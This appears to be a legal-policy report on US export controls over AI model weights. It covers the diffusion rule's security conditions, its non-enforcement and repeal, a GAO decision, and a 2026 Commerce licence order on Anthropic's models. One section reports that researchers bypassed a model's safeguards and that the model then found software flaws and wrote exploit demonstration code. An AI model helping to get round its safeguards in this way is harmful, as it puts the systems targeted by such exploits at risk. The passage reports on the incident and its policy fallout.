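From 15 January 2026, Exception AIA applied only if the recipient kept the weights in a facility that met three sets of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security took most of the conditions from existing federal security standards.

The first set concerned the building and its systems. The facility had to meet the requirements for the most sensitive unclassified federal data held in commercial clouds, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator had to keep guards on patrol at all hours or install an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

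The second set concerned computer security. The operator had to store weights on devices that no other organisation used, log usage, and monitor how much data could flow out through each interface. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed connection, such as one for sending questions to the model.

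For Heron this limit would have been quite low. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill 800 gigabytes. Extracting them over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, would require a steady leak of 51 kilobytes per second, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary office internet connection.

The third set covered staff. Operators had to vet everyone with access to the facility or its systems. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not have unescorted access. Former employees of private companies from those countries needed extra checks.

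These conditions protected weights only after they left the United States. The exception did not require a laboratory that kept the same weights in Texas to meet any of them.

### Weights trained in other countries

BIS also claimed control over some weights that had never been in the United States, using a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US controls to foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment. BIS has long used them for chips, and section 734.9(l) applied the same approach to AI by treating a data centre as a factory and model weights as its product.

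The product rule covered a closed model above the threshold if a developer had trained it in a foreign data centre on advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR. Most leading chips would have qualified, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already claimed jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Modifying the model later did not exempt it. If a French company trained a model on controlled chips and then fine-tuned it on chips outside US jurisdiction, BIS still regarded the weights as subject to its rules.

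If the French company had trained such a model in Lyon, it could have kept the weights there without a licence, because it had not moved them. Sending them to a Brazilian customer would have required an American licence, with a presumption of denial. Giving them to another French company in Marseille would have been an in-country transfer, which required either a licence or exception AIA. The entry would not have applied if a company in Denver had given its weights to a company in Dallas.

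This control would have been hard to enforce. The product rule did not require a foreign laboratory to report that it had crossed the threshold, so BIS would have had to find out for itself. The control also depended on American technology in the chips, so it would have weakened as other countries learned to make competitive chips without that technology.

### Red Flag 28

BIS publishes a list of red flags to help exporters recognise deals that may break the rules. The diffusion rule added red flag 28, for companies that rent out computing power. It applied when a customer wanted to train a covered model and the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the 19 listed places.

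The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the provider would give the finished weights to the customer, which might then export them to its home country without a licence. In that case the provider might have "aided and abetted" a violation. Under the guidance, the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

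A careful provider would have had to find out:

- whether the job would help train a closed model that reached the threshold;
- where the customer and its ultimate parent had their headquarters;
- whether the customer planned to export the weights.

The first of these is difficult for a provider. One that rents out 16,000 chips for 90 days, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, can work out that the job will use about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. But it cannot see whether the customer has already trained the model elsewhere or is using synthetic data from another closed model. It would have had to ask the customer and, usually, rely on the answer.

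The second departed from the 2009 letter on cloud computing, in which BIS said that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. For the largest training jobs, providers now had a reason to trace who owned the customer.

The preamble describes a case narrower than the red flag itself, where a provider in the United States serves the US subsidiary of a foreign company. This was also the most controversial case. The customer is an American company, and giving it the weights within the United States is not an export. ArentFox Schiff warned that the red flag could be "a vast expansion of the EAR" into training services within the United States, depending on how the next administration treated it. An article in the National Law Review argued that the entry and the red flag together created a presumption that some cloud services would lead to an illegal export, and so in effect restricted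 the providers.

That overstates what the guidance required. A provider could continue if the customer credibly answered that the weights would stay in the country. Still, a provider that ignored a published warning would have found it hard to claim later that it had no reason to suspect an export, so cautious companies might have refused such customers or demanded far more information than BIS had asked for.

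### What the government would have learned

The rule contained many reporting duties, but most of them concerned chips. Several came with a standing approval called validated end-user status, which let a data centre abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. These are the documents that could have revealed something about training runs or the recipients of weights:

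| Document | What it could have shown | Who would have had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence application for weights | The proposed recipient, before export | BIS |
| Records of exports under exception AIA | Recipients of weights in the trusted group | The exporter, for five years |
| Classification request | How much compute a model took and whether it was exempt | BIS, if the developer chose to ask |
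| Answer to a Red Flag 28 enquiry | Large training jobs for some foreign-owned customers | The cloud provider |
| Annual security attestation | That a foreign facility storing weights met the standard | The facility, which had to make it available to BIS |
| Usage logs | Use and fine-tuning of models at such a facility | The facility |
| Certificate from a buyer of chips under exception AIA | A promise about training for customers outside the trusted group | The exporter, and BIS for large orders |
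| Customer list from some approved data centres | Names of customers, whatever they were running | BIS, every six months |
| Chip inventory from approved data centres | Where an operator could train large models | BIS, every six months |

None of these was a routine report of a training run. The inventories would have shown how much computing power an operator had, and the customer lists would have shown who was using a site, but neither would have shown that a particular customer had trained a particular model. Only data centres with approval for a single country had to send customer lists. The broader approval, which was open to companies from the 19 listed places, did not require them.

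Recipients of weights would have been just as hard to track. Most exports would probably have taken place under an exception that did not require the exporter to tell BIS who had received the weights. The regulation limits the certificate for chip buyers to chips and related equipment, although King & Spalding told clients that it applied to weights as well. Even for chips, BIS received the certificate only once a buyer's orders reached a total processing performance of 253 million, or about 16,000 high-end processors by Perkins Coie's conversion.

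A laboratory could therefore have sent weights to ten companies in Japan, Germany and Canada and kept their names in its own files. Through licence applications, BIS would have learned more about rejected or doubtful recipients than about the trusted companies that held the weights. BIS expected the whole rule to add only 800 submissions to its existing paperwork and noted that submissions for licence exceptions "are rarely required".

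One condition of validated end-user status came closer to requiring a report on training. Neither an operator with that status nor any of its parent companies or subsidiaries could train a covered model as a cloud service for a customer from outside the 19 listed places without authorisation from BIS, wherever the chips were. An American cloud group that had obtained the status for a data centre in Chile would have needed permission to train such a model in Oregon for an Indian company, and BIS would have learned of the job in advance from the request.

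This condition is the most useful part of the rule for anyone designing a reporting duty. It let BIS regulate a service inside the United States without claiming that the service was an export, because the operator accepted the condition in return for easier access to chips abroad. But operators could avoid the condition by not applying for the status, and it did not prevent an American laboratory from training its own model at home.

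### Training at home and transfers between Americans

The rule barely restricted domestic training. An American company could have trained a closed model in Texas with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold, without telling BIS. It could also have given copies to other American companies and to its permanent foreign staff without a licence or a report.

For domestic customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) urged but did not require cloud providers to take extra steps, as part of their compliance programmes, to find out whether weights would later leave the country. BIS consistently described its aim as managing the "global diffusion" of AI, and ECRA's definitions would have made a broader rule hard to defend.

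### Objections to the rule

The rule's docket received 67 public comments, according to the Federal Register (2025). Chip makers were among the most prominent critics. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted that export controls are an important national security tool. But Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that the association urged BIS to "rethink" a "flawed" rule. The association argued that the chip controls were so complicated and far-reaching that they would damage the American industry's long-term competitiveness.

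BIS had argued in advance that a narrow focus on the most advanced AI would let trade "continue largely unimpeded". That was more plausible for weights than for chips, since the entry covered no existing model and did not restrict online access. The complaint that the rule was too complex was stronger, since specialist law firms gave conflicting accounts of the review policy, the certificate and the test for models built on open ones, and BIS contradicted its own regulation in the preamble. A developer would also have had to track the progress of open models worldwide to know whether its own model was still on the list.

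Critics could also argue that foreign customers would turn to suppliers that did not need American permission. BIS addressed this with the product rule, which put foreign models trained on controlled chips under the same restrictions. The rule would have protected American developers from some competitors, but it required BIS to claim authority over files that foreign companies had made in their own countries. It would not have affected rivals that published their weights.

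Allied governments also had reason to object. Only ten of the 27 members of the European Union were on the list, so a Polish or Portuguese company faced the same presumption of denial as a company from a country with no ties to the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* (2025) argues that countries with access to the most advanced models, and the capacity to deploy them broadly, could gain a significant strategic edge. This is a reason to keep weights from rivals, but it also gives excluded allies a reason to resent the rule.

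BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. An unlisted country could offer assurances to Washington, but these would only have raised its chip quota, not changed the policy on weights. A Polish company could still have used American models online, and a French or American company could have stored weights in Poland under the security conditions. That might have been enough for most commercial purposes, but it would not have satisfied a government that wanted its own companies to hold the weights so that no foreign supplier could cut them off.

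## How the diffusion rule was dropped, May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule and ordered its staff not to enforce it. Many accounts describe this as the repeal, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. For those eighteen months, American companies faced a licence requirement for closed model weights that BIS was not enforcing.

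| Period | What the regulations required for covered weights | What BIS did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Nothing yet, because the compliance date had not arrived | Prepared to apply the rule, then announced on 13 May that it would not |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | A licence or a licence exception | Kept staff under orders not to enforce |
| From 19 November 2026 | Nothing under ECCN 4E091, which no longer exists | Removed the entry |

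### The announcement

The rule took effect a week before President Trump returned to office, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had already told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

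BIS argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork. It also said they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

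The complaint about complexity was fair, as the conflicting law firm summaries had shown. The diplomatic complaint was mainly about the quotas on chips. BIS did not mention model weights in the press release, so it left open whether it rejected the earlier finding that leaked weights were dangerous or only disliked the rule's way of dealing with them.

Headlines such as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) treated the repeal as complete, and so did some lawyers. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) told clients that the rules from before January 2025 were the ones in effect. That was accurate about what BIS would enforce, but not about the regulations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* was more exact, pointing out that BIS had published nothing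 in the Federal Register and that the regulations "still remain unchanged".

BIS could have suspended the weights control quickly by publishing a final rule, because ECRA exempts most BIS rulemaking from prior public comment. In November 2025, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), a final rule with a start date and an end date, suspended a different rule, which covered companies affiliated with those on BIS's blacklists.

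The repeal moved slowly. BIS listed it in the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned rules, saying it meant to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that a final rule had reached the White House budget office for review in late February 2026. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* noted that the diffusion rule was still in the regulations in summer 2026.

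### The GAO decision

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the rescission in the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. That act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule under special procedures. Commerce had not sent the rescission to either house or to GAO.

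Commerce's press release on the rescission existed in two versions. In the PDF, dated 12 May, Commerce "initiated" a rescission. On the web page, dated 13 May, it "announced" one, which could describe a completed repeal. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process, and that the diffusion rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

GAO issued its decision, B-337935, on 12 May 2026 and treated the press release as two separate acts. It agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review. But it concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was final, because Commerce had not asked for comments on the order or described it as a draft, and the order applied to every company at once.

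Commerce made two arguments against that conclusion. The first relied on a test from the federal appeals court in Washington, which treats an agency's action as final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule.

Commerce also argued that it had merely explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. The Congressional Review Act exempts statements about an agency's own procedures only if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO had applied that exemption in 2024, when the Education Department temporarily stopped penalising borrowers who missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept building up, and the department said penalties would return. Commerce, by contrast, had put no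 time limit on the order and was acting as if the diffusion rule's obligations no longer existed. It had even told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO held both that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect and that the press release altered companies' rights and obligations. These holdings are in some tension, because if the licence requirement still bound exporters, their obligations had arguably not changed. GAO's answer was that an agency can substantially affect companies by changing how it judges their compliance, even if the underlying law stays the same. That seems right as a description of how businesses behave, since few would apply for a licence that the licensing agency had publicly disowned.

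GAO relied on a precedent from January 2026, when it had treated a press statement by the regulator of credit unions as a rule too. In that statement, the regulator announced that some credit unions no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. If BIS created a duty to report on AI models and a later administration dropped it by press release, GAO would probably treat that press release as a rule as well.

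Such a finding has little practical effect. GAO can't order an agency to enforce its regulations. Congress could have voted to reject the non-enforcement policy, but President Trump could have vetoed the resolution. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO said that BIS had still not submitted the press release to Congress.

### Companies that exported weights in the meantime

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary closed model from the worked example above, sent its weights to a Brazilian company on 1 July 2025 without a licence. The regulations required one, and BIS was to presume denial of any application. ECRA has a five-year limitation period, so the government could bring a case until mid-2030. A new president will take office in January 2029 and would have about 17 months to bring one. For an export on the last day before the repeal, the period runs until November 2031.

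Exports to trusted recipients were still mostly lawful under the written rules, because exception AIA remained in the regulations. But the exception's security conditions began to apply on 15 January 2026, and developers had little reason to pay for the yearly outside assessments once BIS had said it would not enforce the rule. The most common breach may therefore have occurred when an American developer sent a copy of its own model to a foreign data centre to serve customers there.

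A criminal case would be very hard to bring, because prosecutors would have to prove that a company wilfully broke a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had publicly promised not to enforce. Civil fines are a more realistic threat because they do not require proof of wilfulness. A company would answer that it had relied on the press release. BIS strengthened that defence in its November 2026 rule, where it wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and described the repeal as formalising what it had announced in May 2025. Still, repealing a regulation does not generally excuse earlier breaches of it.

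General Prohibition 10 of the EAR might also affect the recipient. It bans dealing in items involved in a known violation, including storing, using and servicing them. A Brazilian data centre that knew about the missing licence could breach this prohibition by running Heron. Because the prohibition depends on a past violation, it might still apply after BIS removed the control.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the GAO decision mattered. Pillsbury advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, citing the limitation period and General Prohibition 10, though it accepted that companies had arguably relied on the press release. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* described GAO's finding as a "procedural irregularity" that changed nothing for companies following the pre-2025 rules. Neither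 firm predicted that BIS would start fining people for exporting weights. The risk of such fines seems low under the current administration and hard to estimate under the next one.

A licence requirement introduced in November 2023 covered sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement into a new section, as part of its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some chip exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it had applied throughout.

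BIS also directed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* interpreted this as a possible sign of closer enforcement. But BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

That episode should make exporters of weights a little uneasy, because BIS read its own promise more narrowly than some companies had. But BIS would struggle to do the same for weights, because it had relied on a requirement older than the diffusion rule, and weights had no older listing. The general restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses still applied.

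### The formal repeal

BIS repealed the diffusion rule as part of an interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Most of the interim rule concerns chips and a new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. In a press release, BIS (2026) said the interim rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff.

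The repeal removed every main part of the weights control. An investment newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the deletions:

- ECCN 4E091 itself, and the licence requirement attached to it;
- the product rule for weights trained abroad on controlled chips;
- Red Flag 28, the warning to cloud providers;
- exception AIA, and the list of trusted places on which it relied;
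- the definition of "model weights".

BIS also ended the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. It restored the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries and added five more countries.

Morrison Foerster points to two parts of the diffusion rule that survived, both about chips. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a licence exception for the chip-making supply chain. The other is the worldwide reach of the product rule for advanced chips.

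BIS no longer claims jurisdiction over models trained abroad on controlled chips, but it still claims broad jurisdiction over the chips themselves under the product rule for chips. It could later rebuild the old rule for model weights on that basis.

### How long a control made by rule can last

The weights control was in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. An outgoing administration had created it in its last week without prior public comment. The next administration stopped it with a press release and didn't need Congress or a court to act. The companies subject to the control had no reason to sue to restore it.

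BIS could drop a reporting duty created by rule just as easily. Companies would probably stop filing on the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the duty, even if the regulations still required them to file. The damage might be easier to repair than if BIS dropped a licence requirement, because a later administration could ask companies for the missing information, if they had kept records, but could not retrieve weights that had already gone abroad. BIS could not repeal a statutory duty, but officials could still neglect to enforce it.

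BIS could also easily bring a control back. Section 4813 of ECRA gives it the power to list items, and the November rule changed only the regulations. BIS could publish a new entry for weights at any time, with the old threshold or a different one, and make it effective immediately. It would have to explain why the control served the policies in section 4811, but it made that case in detail in January 2025 and could reuse much of it.

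Congress could have made the repeal more lasting by rejecting the diffusion rule under the Congressional Review Act, which bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law allows it. Congress did not do so, so BIS can still restore the 2025 entry word for word.

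## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, that it needed a licence before giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

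Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was limited to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce withdrew the licence requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had promised, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government. No export rule required such reports. The episode is relevant to a reporting duty because it tested how far ECRA extends and showed how much information Commerce can get by using the act as leverage.

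### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement in an is-informed letter. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports and applied until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

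Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models stayed online.

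Commerce lifted the requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he announced in a post that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

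| Period | Licence needed to provide the models to foreign persons | Customers with access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 June | No | The public for Fable 5, trusted partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 to 26 June | Yes, for both models | None |
| 26 to 30 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations and for Anthropic's own staff | Listed organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| From 30 June | No | The public for Fable 5 from 1 July, approved US organisations for Mythos 5 |

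The government kept influence over access to Mythos 5, as the last row shows. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but it said it would continue to coordinate with the government before expanding access to other partners at home and abroad.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The model had then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate the flaw.

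The government's supporters described this as a serious threat that Anthropic had refused to address. Rozenshtein reports that, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

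Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce office that tests AI models.

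Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

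Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence that either side has published, and Commerce has not published a rebuttal. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they only partly address officials' possible concerns. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and controlling it only because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic argued on the first basis. Officials may have been using the second, or they may have feared that someone who had found one bypass would find a worse one. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to bypasses.

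Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models from other companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this led some to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic. Commerce could have answered them by publishing the standard it had applied.

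### The emerging-technology ground

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The provision lets Commerce use an is-informed letter as an interim control. But under 50 U.S.C. § 4817, interim controls apply only to technology that the agencies have already identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Commerce could not have completed that process for these two models in the three days between their release and the letter.

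Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. (They cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817, but the requirement is real.) They also asked whether other models had the same capability, who could restore access, and what criteria that person would use.

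Kessler partly answered them in July, when he testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a reasonable account of is-informed letters in general, but it does not answer the objection about section 4817, under which the interagency process comes before the letter and determines which technologies Commerce may control.

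The government could reply that the agencies had identified AI years earlier. Commerce's 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies did list artificial intelligence as an example, but asking the public about a broad field does not identify a technology within it. The government could also argue that "interim" implies speed, and that Congress cannot have wanted officials to wait for public comments during an emergency. This reading has some practical appeal, but the word more naturally describes a control that applies between the identification of a technology and the final regulation. The best reply is that Commerce didn't need section 4817, because section 4813(a)(15) separately lets it require a licence by individual notice. The four members asked whether Commerce was relying on that power too.

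Section 4817 also contains an exception that could have mattered in court. Commerce may not use the section to control anything described in section 1702(b) of title 50, which protects "informational materials" from emergency economic powers. Congress included this limit in section 4817, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as a limit on Treasury sanctions that the EAR lack. The exception probably does not cover Fable. The essay describes the matching exception in the sanctions rules as one for *preexisting* materials, and a model writes its answers only when a user asks. The model itself exists beforehand, but it is a tool as well as a store of information.

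### The military-intelligence ground

The second provision was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. According to the text on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security may notify a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The risk must concern a country listed for military intelligence, such as China or Russia, or such a country's military-intelligence organisations elsewhere. The bureau does not go through an interagency or public process first.

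Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk that such organisations in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He did not give the facts behind that judgment. Mayer Brown accepts that the judgment had a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. A foreign intelligence service would want a model that finds unknown flaws in software. Hoefer adds that a single-source report connected the order to access by a China-linked group, though Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

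The harder question is whether a risk involving a few countries can justify a licence requirement for every foreigner. The government's best argument is that section 744.22(b) limits the reasons for which BIS can require a licence, but not the destinations the requirement can cover. BIS can require a licence for a shipment to Canada if it fears that the goods will reach a Russian intelligence unit. The same unit could use an online model through an account opened in Canada, and Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account.

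But if that argument is sufficient, "specific exports" means very little. The word "specific" describes the transactions, and an order that covers all foreign recipients of a product in all countries does not specify any. Earlier is-informed letters were much narrower. Just Security says Commerce has fairly regularly used them to require licences for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular parties in China. Mayer Brown says using these grounds for a worldwide requirement is "without precedent".

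The order also fitted the risk poorly. It covered a French engineer whom Anthropic had hired and knew well, but not a company that Russian agents had set up in Delaware, because a US-organised company is not a foreign person. A licence application for the engineer would have faced a presumption of denial, as all applications under section 744.22 do. Commerce avoided that result on 26 June by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement.

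Section 4817 lets Commerce choose the level of control, so it could support a worldwide licence requirement, but only for a technology the agencies have identified. An order under section 744.22(b) can take effect immediately, but the section's wording suits narrower restrictions. Commerce can't combine the breadth of one ground with the speed of the other. An order under section 744.22(b) would have been easier to defend on this point if it had covered only accounts in the listed countries or accounts that showed signs of links to those countries' intelligence services.

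*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the broader case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. This is a good reason for BIS to have power over the transfer of such a model. But both of Lutnick's grounds depend on a separate question, which is whether the model is transferred when a foreigner types a question into it.

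### Weights, model, outputs or access

Lutnick's letter applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", a phrase that could refer to several things.

| What Commerce might have been controlling | Foreign persons affected | Main legal difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Staff who handle them and anyone who receives a copy | Does not affect ordinary users |
| The model as a whole | Unclear, unless using it counts as receiving it | Commerce did not say which controlled item the model is technology *for* |
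| Certain outputs | Users who receive answers containing controlled technology | The letter was not limited to such answers |
| Access | Every user | BIS had long treated remote use as a service |

Model weights are the strongest candidate for an "item", as Rozenshtein argued on 15 June, before the letter's text was public. But a control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and eventually make it harder for American developers to hire from abroad.

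Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology has to be information for some other item, and the letter did not name one. Under Rozenshtein's theory about outputs, that item could be a controlled hacking tool, for example. The Harvard essay replies that the letter mentioned neither outputs nor any item they might help to build. It adds that a ban on future answers concerns only *potential* access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

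The remaining issue is access. BIS's cloud computing letters and its 2016 definition of "release" both suggest that a customer who sends questions to a model on an American server receives no export. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick assumes the opposite in his letter without explaining why. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the older view was right.

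If the older view was right, Anthropic may have shut down more than the law required. The letter's main sentence concerned the export, reexport and transfer of the models. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a reprinted trade report, the letter explained those terms by citing the ordinary definitions in part 734 of the EAR. Anthropic could have argued that it complied by keeping the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff while foreign customers went on using the models. But it had 90 minutes to decide, and it would have risked prosecution by relying on three old advisory letters. Commerce evidently did mean the order to cover access, since the annex of 26 June listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, and they would not have needed listing if they had never needed a licence to use it.

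The letter was also stricter than the diffusion rule, which was still in the regulations in June 2026. That rule exempted the permanent foreign staff of American companies and placed no new restrictions on online use, but Lutnick's letter stopped both kinds of access.

Section 744.6(c), which lets Commerce notify US persons that an activity needs a licence, was better suited to a service. It doesn't require an item to move, so the dispute over access would have mattered less. Commerce would still have needed a link to a listed military-intelligence user, and a licence requirement covering every foreign customer would have been hard to fit within the power. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has worked out which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for new items. Other developers could then check whether their models were covered.

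### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal district court in Washington, DC (case No. 1:26-cv-02225), and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

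According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to issue a preliminary injunction against its enforcement in the meantime. According to the Harvard essay, the complaint also raised the informational materials argument.

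The claim under ECRA was probably the strongest, because it could rest on both the missing identification under section 4817 and the doubt about access. Section 4821 was a serious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim, because it exempts decisions under ECRA from that act's provisions on judicial review. Courts can sometimes still stop an agency that acts entirely outside its statute, but that test is hard to meet. The government could also have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off Legion's American staff, but that argument would not have worked for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly.

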